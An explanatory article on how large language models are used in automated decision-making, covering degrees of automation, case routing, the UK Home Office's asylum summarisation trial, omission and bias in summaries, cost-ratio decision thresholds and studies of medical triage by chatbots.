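# Automated decision making by large language models

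## What does it mean for a language model to make a decision?

In automated decision-making, software decides a case with little or no human involvement. The case may be a benefit claim, a visa application, a grant request or a patient. The decision is whatever changes the person's position, such as starting a payment or rejecting an application. Governments and companies have automated such decisions for decades with fairly simple programs. Many now use large language models, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, for part of the work. This can range from summarising a file to closing the case.

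The older programs were mainly rule engines and statistical scoring models. A rule engine applies rules that people wrote in advance. For example, a rule might refuse a claim that arrives more than 28 days late if the "reason for delay" field contains none of the accepted codes. The facts must already be in fixed fields, and anyone who can open the program can trace a refusal to the rule behind it. Analysts fit a statistical scoring model to records of past cases, such as borrowers who did and did not repay. This gives a weight to each of a fixed set of facts (income, missed payments, age of the account). The model combines the weighted facts into an estimated probability, and the organisation chooses a decision threshold, the estimated probability above which it takes a given action.

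A large language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers, which its developer has trained on enormous quantities of text to predict the next word or piece of a word, and then trained further to follow instructions. To use one, an organisation gives it a prompt, a text containing its instructions, the criteria and the case, and the model generates an answer piece by piece. Caseworkers no longer have to code a hospital letter or a rambling statement of appeal into fields, because the model can take the file as it is. The same model can handle a benefit appeal and then a planning objection with only the prompt changed, and no one has to fit it to the organisation's past decisions first. However, the criteria are now written in ordinary language, and no one can point to the rule or the weight that produced a refusal.

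A language model produces text. The words "appeal dismissed" have no effect until someone arranges for them to do something, such as appear in front of an officer, move a file into another queue, or stop a payment. Whether a language model makes a decision therefore depends at least as much on that arrangement as on the model.

### One appeal, six arrangements

Suppose a woman claims a housing benefit seven weeks after the deadline. The rules let the agency accept a late claim if she had good cause for the whole delay, but an officer rejected her claim, and she appeals. Her forty-page file includes a discharge letter showing that she spent the first five weeks of the delay in hospital. It also includes, on page 31, a note of a phone call at the start of the sixth week, in which a clerk at the agency told her to wait for a form.

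When the model has the smallest role, it summarises the file and an officer decides. The officer has full power to allow or dismiss the appeal and can open the file at any time. But if the summary leaves out the phone call, the woman appears to have let two weeks pass without an excuse, and the officer has no particular reason to look for one.

Next, the agency can add the good-cause rule to the prompt and have the model apply it. The model then outputs findings, for example that the hospital stay excuses weeks one to five and that nothing excuses the rest. The officer can reject any of these findings, but the model now does some of the interpretation. Whether "wait for a form" amounts to good cause is a matter of judgement, and the officer starts from the model's answer.

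In a third arrangement, the model recommends dismissing the appeal and gives a paragraph of reasons. The officer can still allow the appeal, but that now means departing from a written recommendation. These three arrangements are all decision support, in which software gives information or advice to a person who then decides.

Routing means sorting cases into paths, such as automatic approval or closer scrutiny, before anyone decides them, as some insurers do with claims. Suppose the model puts the woman's appeal in a queue for weak cases, where a junior officer spends ten minutes on each, instead of sending it to a senior officer who holds hearings. The junior officer can change the outcome, and so can a supervisor who moves the file, but whoever wrote the sorting instructions has already determined how closely anyone is likely to examine the appeal. Routing can also be a form of deciding,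 rather than a step between recommending and deciding. If one of the paths is automatic approval, sorting a case into that path decides it.

In the fifth arrangement, the model's dismissal takes effect after five working days unless an officer objects. If no officer opens the file in that time, the model has made the decision.

Finally, the model decides the appeal outright, and the dismissal letter goes out without an officer reviewing it. The decision can then change only if a manager reopens the case or the woman appeals again. The staff who wrote the prompt influence how the model handles every appeal, but they have no separate say in hers.

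Engineers who automate the running of computer systems have faced the same question, and their answers apply well here. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of that field, ranks systems by the strongest action they take without a new human decision, not by the model's size or fluency. *Can We Rely on Language Models to Orchestrate Services* (2026) splits authority into the rights to select an action, authorise it, carry it out and recover from it afterwards. A label such as "AI-assisted" leaves out these distinctions. Under the five-day arrangement, the model selects the dismissal, the agency's software carries it out, and the officer has the right to refuse authorisation until the end of the week.

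### Four stages that software can take over

Ranking the arrangements by who makes the final decision leaves out the earlier steps. An older scale of this sort, from research on how people work with machines, has ten levels from full human control to full machine control. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) also distinguishes four stages of work that a machine can take over: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree.

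In the appeal, gathering means collecting the claim form, the discharge letter and the call notes. Analysis means working out how long the delay lasted and which days the evidence covers. The choice is whether to allow or dismiss the appeal, and the action is to change the payment record and send the letter. An agency could automate the first, second and fourth stages almost completely and still truthfully say that an officer makes every decision. But the officer would choose based on material that software had selected and interpreted, instead of reading the files. This illustrates the warning from Parasuraman and his co-authors that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it.

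### Seventeen roles and a test on hospital reports

Language models can support decisions in many ways. In *Who Does What?*, Chappidi, Singh and Krauze (2026) screened 263 papers on language models in decision-making and kept 113, all published between 2023 and 2025. Medicine was the most common field, with 29 papers. The researchers included only work with a human in the loop, meaning a person must act before the decision takes effect, so their review leaves out systems built to bypass people. They still found 17 distinct roles, and 48 of the papers combined two or more.

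Several of the roles differ in ways that would matter to the woman with the late claim:

- A *criteria applicator* works through a set of guidelines. Some researchers put the guidelines in the prompt. Others only named them, or left the model to rely on whatever its training had contained.
- A *second opinion* comes from a model that has the same case as the human decision maker, and sometimes also the human's answer.
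- A *counterargument* model makes the case for the next best alternative, usually after the person has committed to a view. In one of the reviewed studies this reduced people's reliance on wrong explanations, although the model often struggled to produce accurate counterarguments.
- An *implicit reasoner* raises relevant considerations and withholds the answer. Only two of the 113 papers used one, and in one of them the extra effort led a disproportionate number of people to ignore the advice altogether.
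- A *judge* rates an output, often one that another AI system produced.
- An *external explainer* supplies reasons for a prediction that came from somewhere else.

Chappidi and her co-authors then tested whether the role alone changes a model's output. They used written reports of chest scans from Stanford Hospital, for patients whose doctors suspected a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. They removed every report containing "embolism" or a related word, which left the less obvious cases, and drew 50 reports of patients with a clot and 50 of patients without. They gave each report to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, once with each of seven prompts that asked for a yes-or-no judgement. The prompts differed in the role they assigned and in the information they gave about someone else's opinion, which the researchers had made up. The counts below are calculated from the paper's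 accuracy and error rates.

| Role set by the prompt | Correct, of 100 | Clots missed, of 50 | False alarms, of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Predict and explain | 93 | 7 | 0 |
| Predict in an assigned persona | 94 | 6 | 0 |
| Second opinion, doctor said yes | 94 | 5 | 1 |
| Second opinion, doctor said no | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| Judge an AI system's yes | 95 | 3 | 2 |
| Judge an AI system's no | 87 | 6 | 7 |

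The two second-opinion rows are the most telling. A fictitious doctor's "no" in place of a "yes" doubled the number of missed clots, from five to ten. In six of the hundred reports GPT-4o's answer matched the doctor's whichever answer the doctor had given, so on those six the hospital would have received an echo and filed it as a second opinion. The pull was stronger towards "no": the error rates imply agreement with the doctor on 60 reports when the doctor had said no and on 46 when the doctor had said yes. (The paper's table of agreement rates has these two figures the other way round, but its text describes the higher rate as belonging to "no".)

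Six reports are not many, and the difference between the two second-opinion prompts is only just statistically significant (p = 0.031). The paper's pairwise test finds no significant difference in the judge rows, despite the seemingly larger gap between 87 and 95 correct, because it compares how often each prompt led to a "yes". Those totals were nearly equal, at 51 and 49, although the errors behind them were quite different. The study also covers a single model, now an old one, with one wording for each role, and no doctor used the outputs. Half the sampled patients had a clot, against about 5% of the pool they were drawn from, so the counts don't indicate error rates on a ward. The paper claims only that the choice of role can shift a model's answers, and the evidence is good enough to support that.

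They also had GPT-4o explain predictions that it had not made. When they asked it to explain a "yes" and, separately, a "no" on the same report, it cited the same small defect in an artery both times, once as a sign of a clot and once as possibly too slight for a diagnosis. Both readings may be fair when a scan is borderline. But an agency that has a model write the reasons for dismissing an appeal should expect that the model could also have written reasons for allowing it.

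### When the signature and the decision come apart

The outcome may already be settled before a file reaches the person who signs the decision, even though the decision formally belongs to that person. Routing is the clearest example, because it can settle the outcome without producing a verdict.

One documented example is the UK Home Office's "streaming tool", which was not a language model. *When Is a Decision Automated?* (Palmiotto, 2024) describes how, between 2015 and 2020, the tool sorted visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality, and officers examined the higher levels more closely. When two civil society organisations brought a legal challenge, the Home Office replied that the tool was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". This was formally correct, but applicants of certain nationalities waited longer and were more likely to be refused. These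 outcomes do not prove that the sorting caused the refusals, because the Home Office never fully disclosed how the tool worked, and officers might have refused many of the same people anyway. David Bolt, then the UK's chief inspector of borders and immigration, reached no conclusion about how the tool affected decision makers and, as the immigration-law site EIN reported, urged the department to "demystify" it. The Home Office withdrew the tool in August 2020, before a court could hear the case. It later adopted another routing system, which the inspectorate examined in *An inspection of visit visa operations December 2022 to January 2023*.

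Not all routing has consequences this serious. The scheme under which European residents applied to stay in Britain after Brexit had received more than 7.2 million applications by March 2023, and its software assigned the more complex ones to more senior caseworkers. A sorting mistake there mostly means that a caseworker gets an unsuitable file. Since 2019 the Home Office has also sorted couples who register to marry into green and red groups to detect sham marriages. A red rating could lead to interviews, home visits and a delay of up to seventy days, so it could place a heavy burden on a couple even if an officer eventually cleared them.

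Binns and Veale (2021), in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, argue that automation early in a process can rule out later outcomes despite human input, and that focusing on the final step hides this. Their examples are stylised versions of real systems, so they show that the problem can arise but not how often it does. They also point out that an organisation may automate decisions for some people and not for others within the same process. Norway's immigration directorate does this with family immigration and citizenship applications. Software grants the straightforward ones, and a caseworker handles the rest. Palmiotto counts these approvals as automated decisions. A caseworker makes any refusal, but only for applicants the software has not approved, and the caseworker knows this.

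A recommendation can have the same effect as a queue. Suppose the officer in the invented appeal has ten minutes, a one-page summary that omits the phone call, and a draft dismissal ready to sign. She keeps all her formal powers, but to use them she would have to suspect that something was missing and find the time to read as far as page 31. European data protection law reserves its strictest safeguards for decisions based solely on automated processing, which gives an agency a reason to have her sign whether or not she can do that reading.

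## Why are summaries and plausible answers attractive in decision work?

Real caseworkers are often as short of time as the officer in the invented appeal. In the UK, Home Office staff interview people who claim asylum and then decide their claims, partly from transcripts that can run to 50 pages or more. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026) includes a July 2025 survey of these decision-makers by the borders inspectorate. Of the 252 who answered, 211 believed that senior managers prioritised the quantity of their output, and only 12 agreed that their targets were at the right level. People typically left the job after about eleven months, so many were fairly new to it. A tool that turns 50 pages into a short summary would understandably appeal to them and to their managers.

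Most case files consist largely of letters, interview notes, medical reports and statements in the applicant's own words. A language model can process all of these without anyone first converting them into structured data.

A large language model also needs no labelled training data, meaning past cases with known outcomes, so even an agency with a new benefit can write a prompt and try it on real files the same day. But labelled cases are useful for testing as well, because an analyst can hold some back and count a scoring model's mistakes on them. An agency that never collects such cases saves months of work but loses the easiest way to find out how often its new tool is wrong.

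A language model produces an answer in seconds, usually for much less than the cost of a caseworker's time, and the answer looks like finished work. A scoring model might return 0.37, which someone would still have to explain to the applicant, whereas a language model returns a decision with reasons, in paragraphs that an officer can paste into a letter. The output also fits the office's existing forms, templates and habits.

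### What goes in, what comes out and who acts on it

The attraction is similar in courts. According to Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals*, UK immigration judges have training and official approval to use a restricted version of Microsoft's Copilot chatbot, while 104,400 asylum appeals are waiting. They can have it summarise the parties' bundles of evidence, build a timeline and list the disputed issues. They are told not to use it for analysis, and the courts service says it plays no part in weighing evidence. That boundary is hard to keep, because an issue missing from the list may get little attention at the hearing, and judges can also ask the tool whether a decision has left out any evidence.

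The immigration and court rows in the table below describe these British tools. The other rows show a typical design for each field, though organisations differ in whom they allow to act on the output. The last column gives examples of older software, which people often group with language models as "AI".

| Field | Material given to the model | What it returns | Who acts on it | Older software in the field |
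|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | CV, cover letter, job description | Notes on fit, suggested shortlist | Recruiter | Keyword filters |
| Lending | Bank statements, letters explaining missed payments | Income figures, draft credit memo | Loan officer | Credit scores |
| Benefits and social care | Claim form, medical letters, care notes | Summary of needs, suggested finding | Caseworker or social worker | Fraud-risk scores |
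| Immigration | Asylum interview transcript | Short summary | Home Office decision-maker | Visa "streaming tool" |
| Courts | Bundles of evidence | Summary, timeline, list of issues | Immigration judge | Reoffending scores |
| Medicine | Scan reports, clinical notes | Suggested diagnosis, draft note | Doctor | Early-warning scores based on vital signs |
| Content moderation | Post, conversation around it, platform rules | Label, with the relevant rule | Platform software, or a moderator for unclear posts | Matching against known banned images |
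| Customer refunds | Complaint, order history, refund policy | Refund or refusal, with a reply | Payment software up to a set amount, then a member of staff | Fraud scores |
| Grading and peer review | Essay and marking scheme, or a manuscript | Mark with comments, or draft review | Teacher or editor | Multiple-choice marking |
| Military planning | Intelligence reports, orders | Summary, candidate plans | Staff officers and their commander | Logistics models |

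An organisation may use both kinds of software on one case. A bank's scoring model might estimate the chance that an applicant will default, while a language model extracts her income from her bank statements and drafts the memo. The bank can check its default estimates against later repayments, but someone has to reread the statements to find an error in the extracted income.

In the inspectorate's survey of 252 asylum decision-makers, 95 (38%) had used Asylum Policy Search, a chat-based tool that finds and summarises the Home Office's information on applicants' home countries. Only six had used the department's tool for summarising interviews, which was not yet in general use. Thirty-eight (15%) had used other AI tools, and 142 (56%) had used none. Of the 138 who gave an opinion on accuracy, including those who neither agreed nor disagreed, 72 agreed that the tools they had used provided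 accurate and relevant information.

The 38 are interesting because staff can adopt a chatbot without waiting for their employer. The Home Office does not permit Copilot in asylum interviews or decisions, yet Tuckett reported evidence that staff had used Copilot and ChatGPT inappropriately in interviews and decision letters. Managers told the inspectors they had dealt with these instances. The survey does not show how many of the 38 had broken the rules. It covers one workforce in one month, so it is a poor guide to adoption elsewhere.

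### Why fluency is weak evidence

A well-organised memo from a junior colleague is some evidence that she read the file, because it is hard to write one without doing so. The same inference fails for a language model, which generates likely text. Its summary can be well organised and still omit the decisive fact, or include a sentence that is typical of case summaries but false of this case.

A sign such as good prose should raise an officer's confidence in an answer only to the extent that it is more common in right answers than in wrong ones. Suppose that 90% of a junior colleague's memos reach the right result, and that 80% of the right ones are well organised, compared with 20% of the wrong ones. A well-organised memo is then right about 97% of the time. Now suppose that a model is also right 90% of the time, but writes fluently in 99% of its right answers and 98% of its wrong ones. An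 officer who reads a fluent answer from the model should still put the chance that it is right at about 90%, but years of reading colleagues' memos may have taught her to trust good prose more than that.

Detailed reasons have the same weakness. In the hospital test by Chappidi and her co-authors, GPT-4o could cite the same small defect in an artery to support opposite diagnoses. Details become useful evidence when someone checks them against the source, but the summary was supposed to save that work.

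### How a summary can change the outcome

The simplest way is omission. Suppose a man appeals against the refusal of a disability payment, and the rules give him 28 days from the day he received the decision. The agency dated its letter 3 March. He was away, and a note on page 12 of the file shows that he received the letter on 2 April. His appeal reached the agency on 14 April. The model produces a two-sentence summary:

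> The agency refused the claim on 3 March. The appeal arrived on 14 April.

Both sentences are true. An officer who counts from 3 March gets 42 days and rejects the appeal as two weeks late. Counting from 2 April gives 12 days, so the appeal was in time with 16 days to spare. If the first sentence had ended "in a letter he received on 2 April", the officer would have accepted the appeal as in time.

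An ordinary accuracy check would not catch this, because each sentence in the summary is correct when compared with the file. Page references would help only a little, because they would take the officer to the letter and the appeal form but not to page 12, since nothing in the summary came from there. It would be safer to have the model answer a fixed question, such as "When did the appellant receive the decision?", because a blank answer is at least visible, but whoever writes the questions has to know in advance which facts will matter.

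Emphasis is harder to detect, because two summaries can contain much the same facts and still leave different impressions of how serious a case is. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested whether a person's gender alone could have this effect. He started with social workers' descriptions of the needs of 617 older people in one London borough, and used Llama 3, a model from Meta, to make a copy of each with the gender changed. He left out descriptions that would make no sense after the change, such as those mentioning a mastectomy, and dropped any pair whose sentences no longer matched in number and length. Four models then summarised both versions at six settings for maximum length. This made 29,616 summaries, or 14,808 pairs. (Local Government Lawyer's *Large language models used by councils in England to support social workers* gives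 the larger number as the number of pairs.)

Rickman compared the tone of the summaries, how often they mentioned subjects such as health and appearance, and how often individual words occurred. Llama 3 showed no significant difference between men and women on any of these measures. Gemma, a Google model of similar size, also from 2024, showed the largest differences of the four. Its summaries of men were more negative and focused more on physical and mental health. Local Government Lawyer reported that they also used "disabled", "unable" and "complex" significantly more often. Digital Watch's *AI tools risk gender bias in women's health care* gives one example, in which the summary of an 84-year-old man mentioned a "complex medical history" and "poor mobility", while the summary of the same notes about a woman suggested that she was "independent" despite her limitations.

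In this setting, the gloomier summary may well be more useful. Councils allocate care according to need, so a woman whose summary makes her sound as if she is coping could receive less care. Rickman measured differences in the text, but no social worker used these summaries to allocate care, so the effect on care was not tested. The descriptions were also short, at 200 to 500 words, while a real care record can span decades.

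Google responded that Rickman had tested the first generation of Gemma when the third was already out. That is a fair point, but it doesn't show that the later versions are free of the problem. Llama 3's good result doesn't show that its successors are free of it either. Two models of similar size from the same year behaved very differently, so a council would have to test the model it uses, and test again when the supplier changes it. Rickman has published his code, which should make this fairly easy.

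Overstatement turns a limited claim into a broad one. A hospital letter might report that a treatment helped most of the patients in a twelve-week trial. If the summary says that "the treatment is effective", an officer may conclude that the applicant should have recovered by now. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) checked for this in 4,900 research summaries written by ten models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and LLaMA. Even when told to be accurate, three of the models overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases.

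Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries with human-written summaries of the same articles. The odds of a broad generalisation were 4.85 times as high for the models (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). They describe this as "nearly five times more likely", but an odds ratio can be much larger than the ratio of probabilities when an error is common. If people overgeneralised in 20% of their summaries, for example, the models would have done so in about 55% of theirs. That would be a little under three times as often, which is still a large difference.

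Asking for accuracy did not help. Peters told Healthcare in Europe that people may expect a more reliable summary if they ask ChatGPT to avoid inaccuracies, but that the findings "prove the opposite". An agency should therefore not count an instruction such as "be accurate and complete" as a safeguard until it has tested its effect. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of words is, and testing models for this fault before using them.

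The study has limits that matter for casework. PsyPost's *AI chatbots often misrepresent scientific studies* notes that the researchers tried only a few types of prompt, that most of the texts were medical, and that experts wrote the human summaries, which set a high standard for comparison. The Claude models were more faithful to the originals than the others. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones, but the paper dates from March 2025, so it cannot show whether that continued. The percentages also don't transfer to asylum transcripts, which are quite unlike journal articles.

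A sentence that is faithful to its source can still mislead if the reader understands it differently from the writer. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2025) found that laypeople, scientists and language models differed in how they interpreted statements with no quantity in them, such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events". "The applicant's neighbours threatened him" also gives no quantity, and could mean two neighbours on one evening or the whole street for a year.

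Finally, a model can invent something that is not in the file, such as an arrest the applicant never mentioned. Invention is probably the best known of these faults, and it may be the easiest to catch in casework. An officer who doubts the arrest can search the transcript for it, but she has nothing to search for when the model leaves something out.

### The Home Office trial

The most detailed public test of such summaries in casework is the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). The tool, Asylum Case Summarisation, produces a short summary of an interview transcript. The department tried it in two decision-making units, chosen because they were available. In the first eight weeks, in May and June 2024, 60 decision-makers had the tool and 15 did not. In a second eight-week period, in September and October, 45 had it and 15 did not. Staff logged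 information about their own cases, 334 in the groups with the tool and 95 in the comparison groups.

Decision-makers with the tool reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster on average, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. About 58,500 asylum cases were waiting for a first decision in October 2025. A saving of 23 minutes on each would total about 22,000 hours, if the pilot's result held everywhere and no one had to spend time checking the summaries.

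In the pilot, technical specialists reviewed every summary before a decision-maker could use it, and they removed 9% for being inaccurate or missing information. The Home Office did not publish how many of these were inaccurate and how many were missing information, or how serious the faults were. The 23 minutes comes from the decision-makers' logs, and the department gave no figure for the specialists' time.

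Only 26 of the first 60 decision-makers replied to the survey, and the head counts here are calculated from the published percentages. Twenty (77%) felt that the summary helped them understand a case quickly, and 17 (65%) would continue to use the tool, but only 11 (42%) felt that it gave the right amount of information. Six (23%) were not fully confident in the summaries, even though they saw only summaries that the specialists had passed. Some of those interviewed later had saved little time because the summary did not show where in the transcript its information came from. The designers had left out source references to keep the pilot technically simple.

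The Home Office concluded that the tool did not affect the quality of decisions, but the evidence for this is thin. Assessors checked a sample of decisions from both groups and upheld similar proportions, though the department published neither the sample size nor the proportions. If faulty summaries had changed the outcome in 2% of the 334 cases, that would be about seven decisions, and a sample could easily have included one or none of them. Matching the existing quality is also a modest standard, because the inspectors calculated that only 54% of sampled asylum decisions in the year to October 2025 were of satisfactory quality (the Home Office's own figure was 62%).

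The department also asked decision-makers about over-reliance, and none of the interviewees felt that the summary had influenced their decisions. This is reassuring about influence they would have noticed, but it cannot rule out the effect of an omission, because people who never saw a fact can't report that its absence influenced them.

### What followed the trial

The Home Office had recommended fixing the tool's known limitations before a full rollout and monitoring it closely in the early stages. In *Asylum* (2026), the Home Office's written reply to Parliament of 20 April, the minister Alex Norris answered a question about error rates by repeating the 9% and 23% figures from the pilot. A week later the tool was in use, though one Home Office answer of 28 April described it as operational and another of the same date as "not yet fully operational".

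In the first of those answers, Norris listed the safeguards: decision-makers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim, regular quality checks test whether they have considered every document, and the department was setting up a way for staff to report errors. He did not mention specialists checking each summary before use. If that check ended with the pilot, decision-makers now receive the kind of summary it used to stop, which would be about one in eleven at the pilot's rate.

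Sara Alsherif of the Open Rights Group, a digital-rights campaign, and Sanjana Deen of SOAS University of London have called for the tool's suspension. They write in *AI in Asylum Decisions* (2026) that the tool runs on GPT-4o, that applicants are not told of its use and cannot correct the summaries, and that the Home Office has refused to disclose the prompt. They also object that decision-makers have no duty to verify a summary against the transcript. Both this objection and the minister's statement can be true, because an officer can read every page, as the rules require, without comparing it line by line with a summary she read first.

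The disagreement is over how the summaries saved 23 minutes. Several users said the summary reminded them what a claim was about. Someone returning to a transcript after a few weeks could save time this way and still read all of it. But if people saved time by reading less of the transcript, they weakened the safeguard the minister relies on. The trial cannot settle this because it logged how long people took but not which pages they read.

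Other critics focus on the kind of text the tool produces. In March 2026, barristers commissioned by the Open Rights Group argued that its use is probably unlawful. EIN quotes their point that such tools "create new text" for the decision-maker instead of indexing what is already there. Johari (2026) adds that the summary does not show where it diverges from the applicant's account. Source references would partly address this objection, but they would not reveal omissions.

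Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) points out that the distribution of the faulty summaries by nationality or language is not publicly known. An average of 9% could hide a much higher rate for, say, interviews through an interpreter in a less common language. The Home Office compared the outcomes of claims for the most common nationality and found no significant difference between the groups, but it acknowledged that the pilot was too small to test for every characteristic.

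The department completed equality and data protection assessments before the pilots. In a Home Office answer of 13 April 2026, Norris said the department intended to publish an updated equality assessment once both tools were in operation and had not yet decided whether to publish the data protection assessment. Neither was public when Alsherif and Deen wrote in June. That month the Information Commissioner, who rules on freedom of information disputes, found in the ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026) that the department was entitled to withhold further information about its evaluation of the pilots.

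The Home Office has since said that it regularly evaluates the tools and plans to publish updated results, according to UA.News' *ORG says AI is being secretly used by the UK Home Office*, which relays a Guardian report. The most useful figure those results could include is the share of summaries with a serious error when no specialist has checked them, broken down by nationality and interview language.

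## How does a model turn a case file into a verdict?

A summary comes from one step of a longer process, and much of that process is ordinary software. In the disability appeal above, the man had 28 days from the day he received a decision, and the only record of that day was a note on page 12. An agency that wanted to automate appeals like his would probably need about seven steps, and each can introduce its own kind of error:

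1. Collect the documents. Software gathers the decision letter, the appeal form and any notes. If the note sits in another system, the model works without it. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) argues that training teaches a model to extend the text it has and not to register what is absent, so the model may well not ask for the note.
2. Extract the facts. The model fills in fields such as "date received". It may enter 3 March, the date on the letter, or drop a fact altogether, as summaries can.
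3. Insert the criteria. Software adds the deadline rule to the prompt. If someone has pasted in last year's rule or left out an exception, the model will probably apply the wrong rule.
4. Generate an answer. The model writes findings and a conclusion. It may misapply the rule, and a change of wording alone can alter the result.
5. Convert the answer to a label. A program turns the text into "allow" or "reject", so "late, unless the letter reached him on or after 17 March" may become "reject". The program can also miss the label. When Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, ran 1,680 trials, their software failed nine times to find a label that the chatbot had given.
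6. Check the result against fixed rules. A few lines of code count the days. They catch bad arithmetic, but if step two supplied 3 March, they return 42 days and confirm the wrong rejection.
7. Act or escalate. Software sends the letter, or escalates the case, which means passing it to a person. If the cut-off is in the wrong place, officers spend their time on easy appeals while doubtful rejections go out unread.

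An agency can check the first six steps against the file and the rules. To check the seventh, it also has to decide which mistakes it would rather make, which it can't determine from the file.

### A probability and a cost ratio

Suppose a nurse on a telephone line thinks there is a 10% chance that a caller is having an emergency. To decide whether to send him to hospital, she also has to judge how much worse it is to leave an emergency at home than to send in someone who turns out to be fine. So two nurses could agree on the 10% and give opposite advice without either making a medical mistake.

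The cost ratio, r, expresses that view. Count a needless trip as a cost of 1 and a missed emergency as a cost of r, and let p be the probability of an emergency. If the nurse sends the caller in, the trip is needless with probability 1 − p, so the average cost is 1 − p. If she keeps him at home, she misses an emergency with probability p, at an average cost of rp. Sending him in is cheaper when

1 − p < rp, which rearranges to p > 1/(1 + r).

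The decision threshold is 50% when r = 1, about 17% when r = 5 and about 9% when r = 10. So the caller with a 10% chance stays at home when r = 5 but goes to hospital when r = 10.

The same formula applies whenever one error is worse than the other. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) uses the 9% threshold for computer-security alerts, assuming that a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) uses a ratio of four in a cancer example, which gives a threshold of 20% for starting chemotherapy.

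The ratio can also be below one. If an agency thinks wrongly rejecting a claim is five times as bad as wrongly paying one, then r is 1/5 for the action "reject", and the agency should reject only when the chance that the claimant is ineligible exceeds 83%. Any cut-off an agency uses implies a ratio, even if the agency has never discussed it.

The derivation assumes that correct decisions carry no penalty and that all errors of the same kind are equally bad. It also treats p as the true probability, which is a large assumption when p comes from a language model.

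### ChatGPT Health and the 64 emergencies

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which gives the public health advice, including how urgently to see a doctor. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it that month in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote two versions of each of 30 medical scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood test results. For each of these 60 cases they varied the patient's race and sex, whether someone had offered a misleading opinion about the symptoms, and whether a barrier such as insurance problems made care hard to get. This gave 16 variants per case and 960 answers in total. Each time, the tool had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department now, and the researchers compared its choice with the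 level three physicians had assigned.

Only four of the 60 cases were clear emergencies, and their variants produced 64 answers. In 33 of these (52%), the tool recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of emergency care. The four cases came from just two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses, so the 52% figure is largely a result about one asthma patient. The tool's explanations mentioned his warning signs, such as slightly raised carbon dioxide, but discounted them because he could still speak in full sentences. The tool missed none of the textbook emergencies, such as stroke and anaphylaxis, in 128 further answers.

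In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the test in July as a question of how to weigh errors. They excluded the cases for which physicians had accepted either of the two most urgent levels, which left the 64 emergencies and 512 other cases. The tool needlessly sent about 10% of the 512 to the emergency department.

Compare it with an imaginary tool that catches 97% of emergencies and raises false alarms on 20% of the rest:

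| | ChatGPT Health | Imaginary tool |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies missed, of 64 | 33 | 2 |
| Needless referrals, of 512 | 51 | 102 |
| Total cost at 1:1 | 84 | 104 |
| Total cost at 5:1 | 216 | 112 |

If a missed emergency counts no more than a needless trip, ChatGPT Health has a lower weighted error total than the imaginary tool. If a missed emergency counts five times as much, ChatGPT Health's total is nearly twice as high as the imaginary tool's. The totals are equal at a ratio of about 1.6. Few doctors would put the ratio that low, so the imaginary tool looks clearly better on these cases.

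However, about one in nine of these cases was an emergency. If only one in a hundred of the tool's real users had an emergency, the imaginary tool would catch 49 more emergencies per 10,000 users, but it would also send 990 more people to hospital unnecessarily. It would then be worth having only if a missed emergency were more than 20 times as bad as an unnecessary trip. Many people would still accept that, but an emergency department might not have room for the extra 990 people.

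### Recovering a model's priorities

Yamin and colleagues wanted to know whether the tool had failed to recognise the emergencies or had recognised them but applied too high a threshold for acting on them. They tested GPT-5-mini, which Ramaswamy and colleagues name as the model behind the tool, and five other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They ran each model at three settings for how much it reasons before answering, for a total of 18 configurations.

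In one query, the model received a case and gave only the probability, between 0 and 1, that the patient needed emergency care. In a separate query, it received the same case and answered yes or no to whether the patient should go to the emergency department now. Because the probability query did not include the decision question, the model could not adjust the number to fit a decision.

The researchers then looked for the cost ratio that best explained the decisions. If a model refers almost everyone to whom it assigns a probability above 20% and almost no one below that, its threshold is 20%, and solving 1/(1 + r) = 0.2 gives a ratio of 4. Real decisions don't divide this cleanly, so they estimated the threshold by fitting a logistic model (a standard way to relate a yes-or-no choice to a number). The resulting rule generally matched 80% to 100% of a model's decisions. This analysis used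 1,248 variants, including the borderline cases and the textbook emergencies.

The models were good at ranking patients. In the main comparison, they gave a randomly chosen emergency a higher probability than a randomly chosen other case at least 95% of the time. But they used the ranking differently. With no priority stated, the other models in that comparison caught 94% to 100% of the emergencies and raised false alarms on 12% to 28% of the remaining cases. Across all 18 configurations, the recovered ratios ranged from moderate to strong weight on safety and shifted when only the reasoning setting changed, so a hospital could not have guessed its model's ratio in advance.

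The researchers also stated the priority in the prompt, at seven ratios from 1:100 to 100:1, and checked whether the decisions followed:

- The OpenAI and DeepSeek models tracked the stated ratio closely when they reasoned first. GPT-5.4 did so even with minimal reasoning.
- GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models stayed in a narrow range when reasoning was off, almost whatever the prompt asked for.
- Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 always moved in the right direction but not far enough, especially at the extreme ratios.

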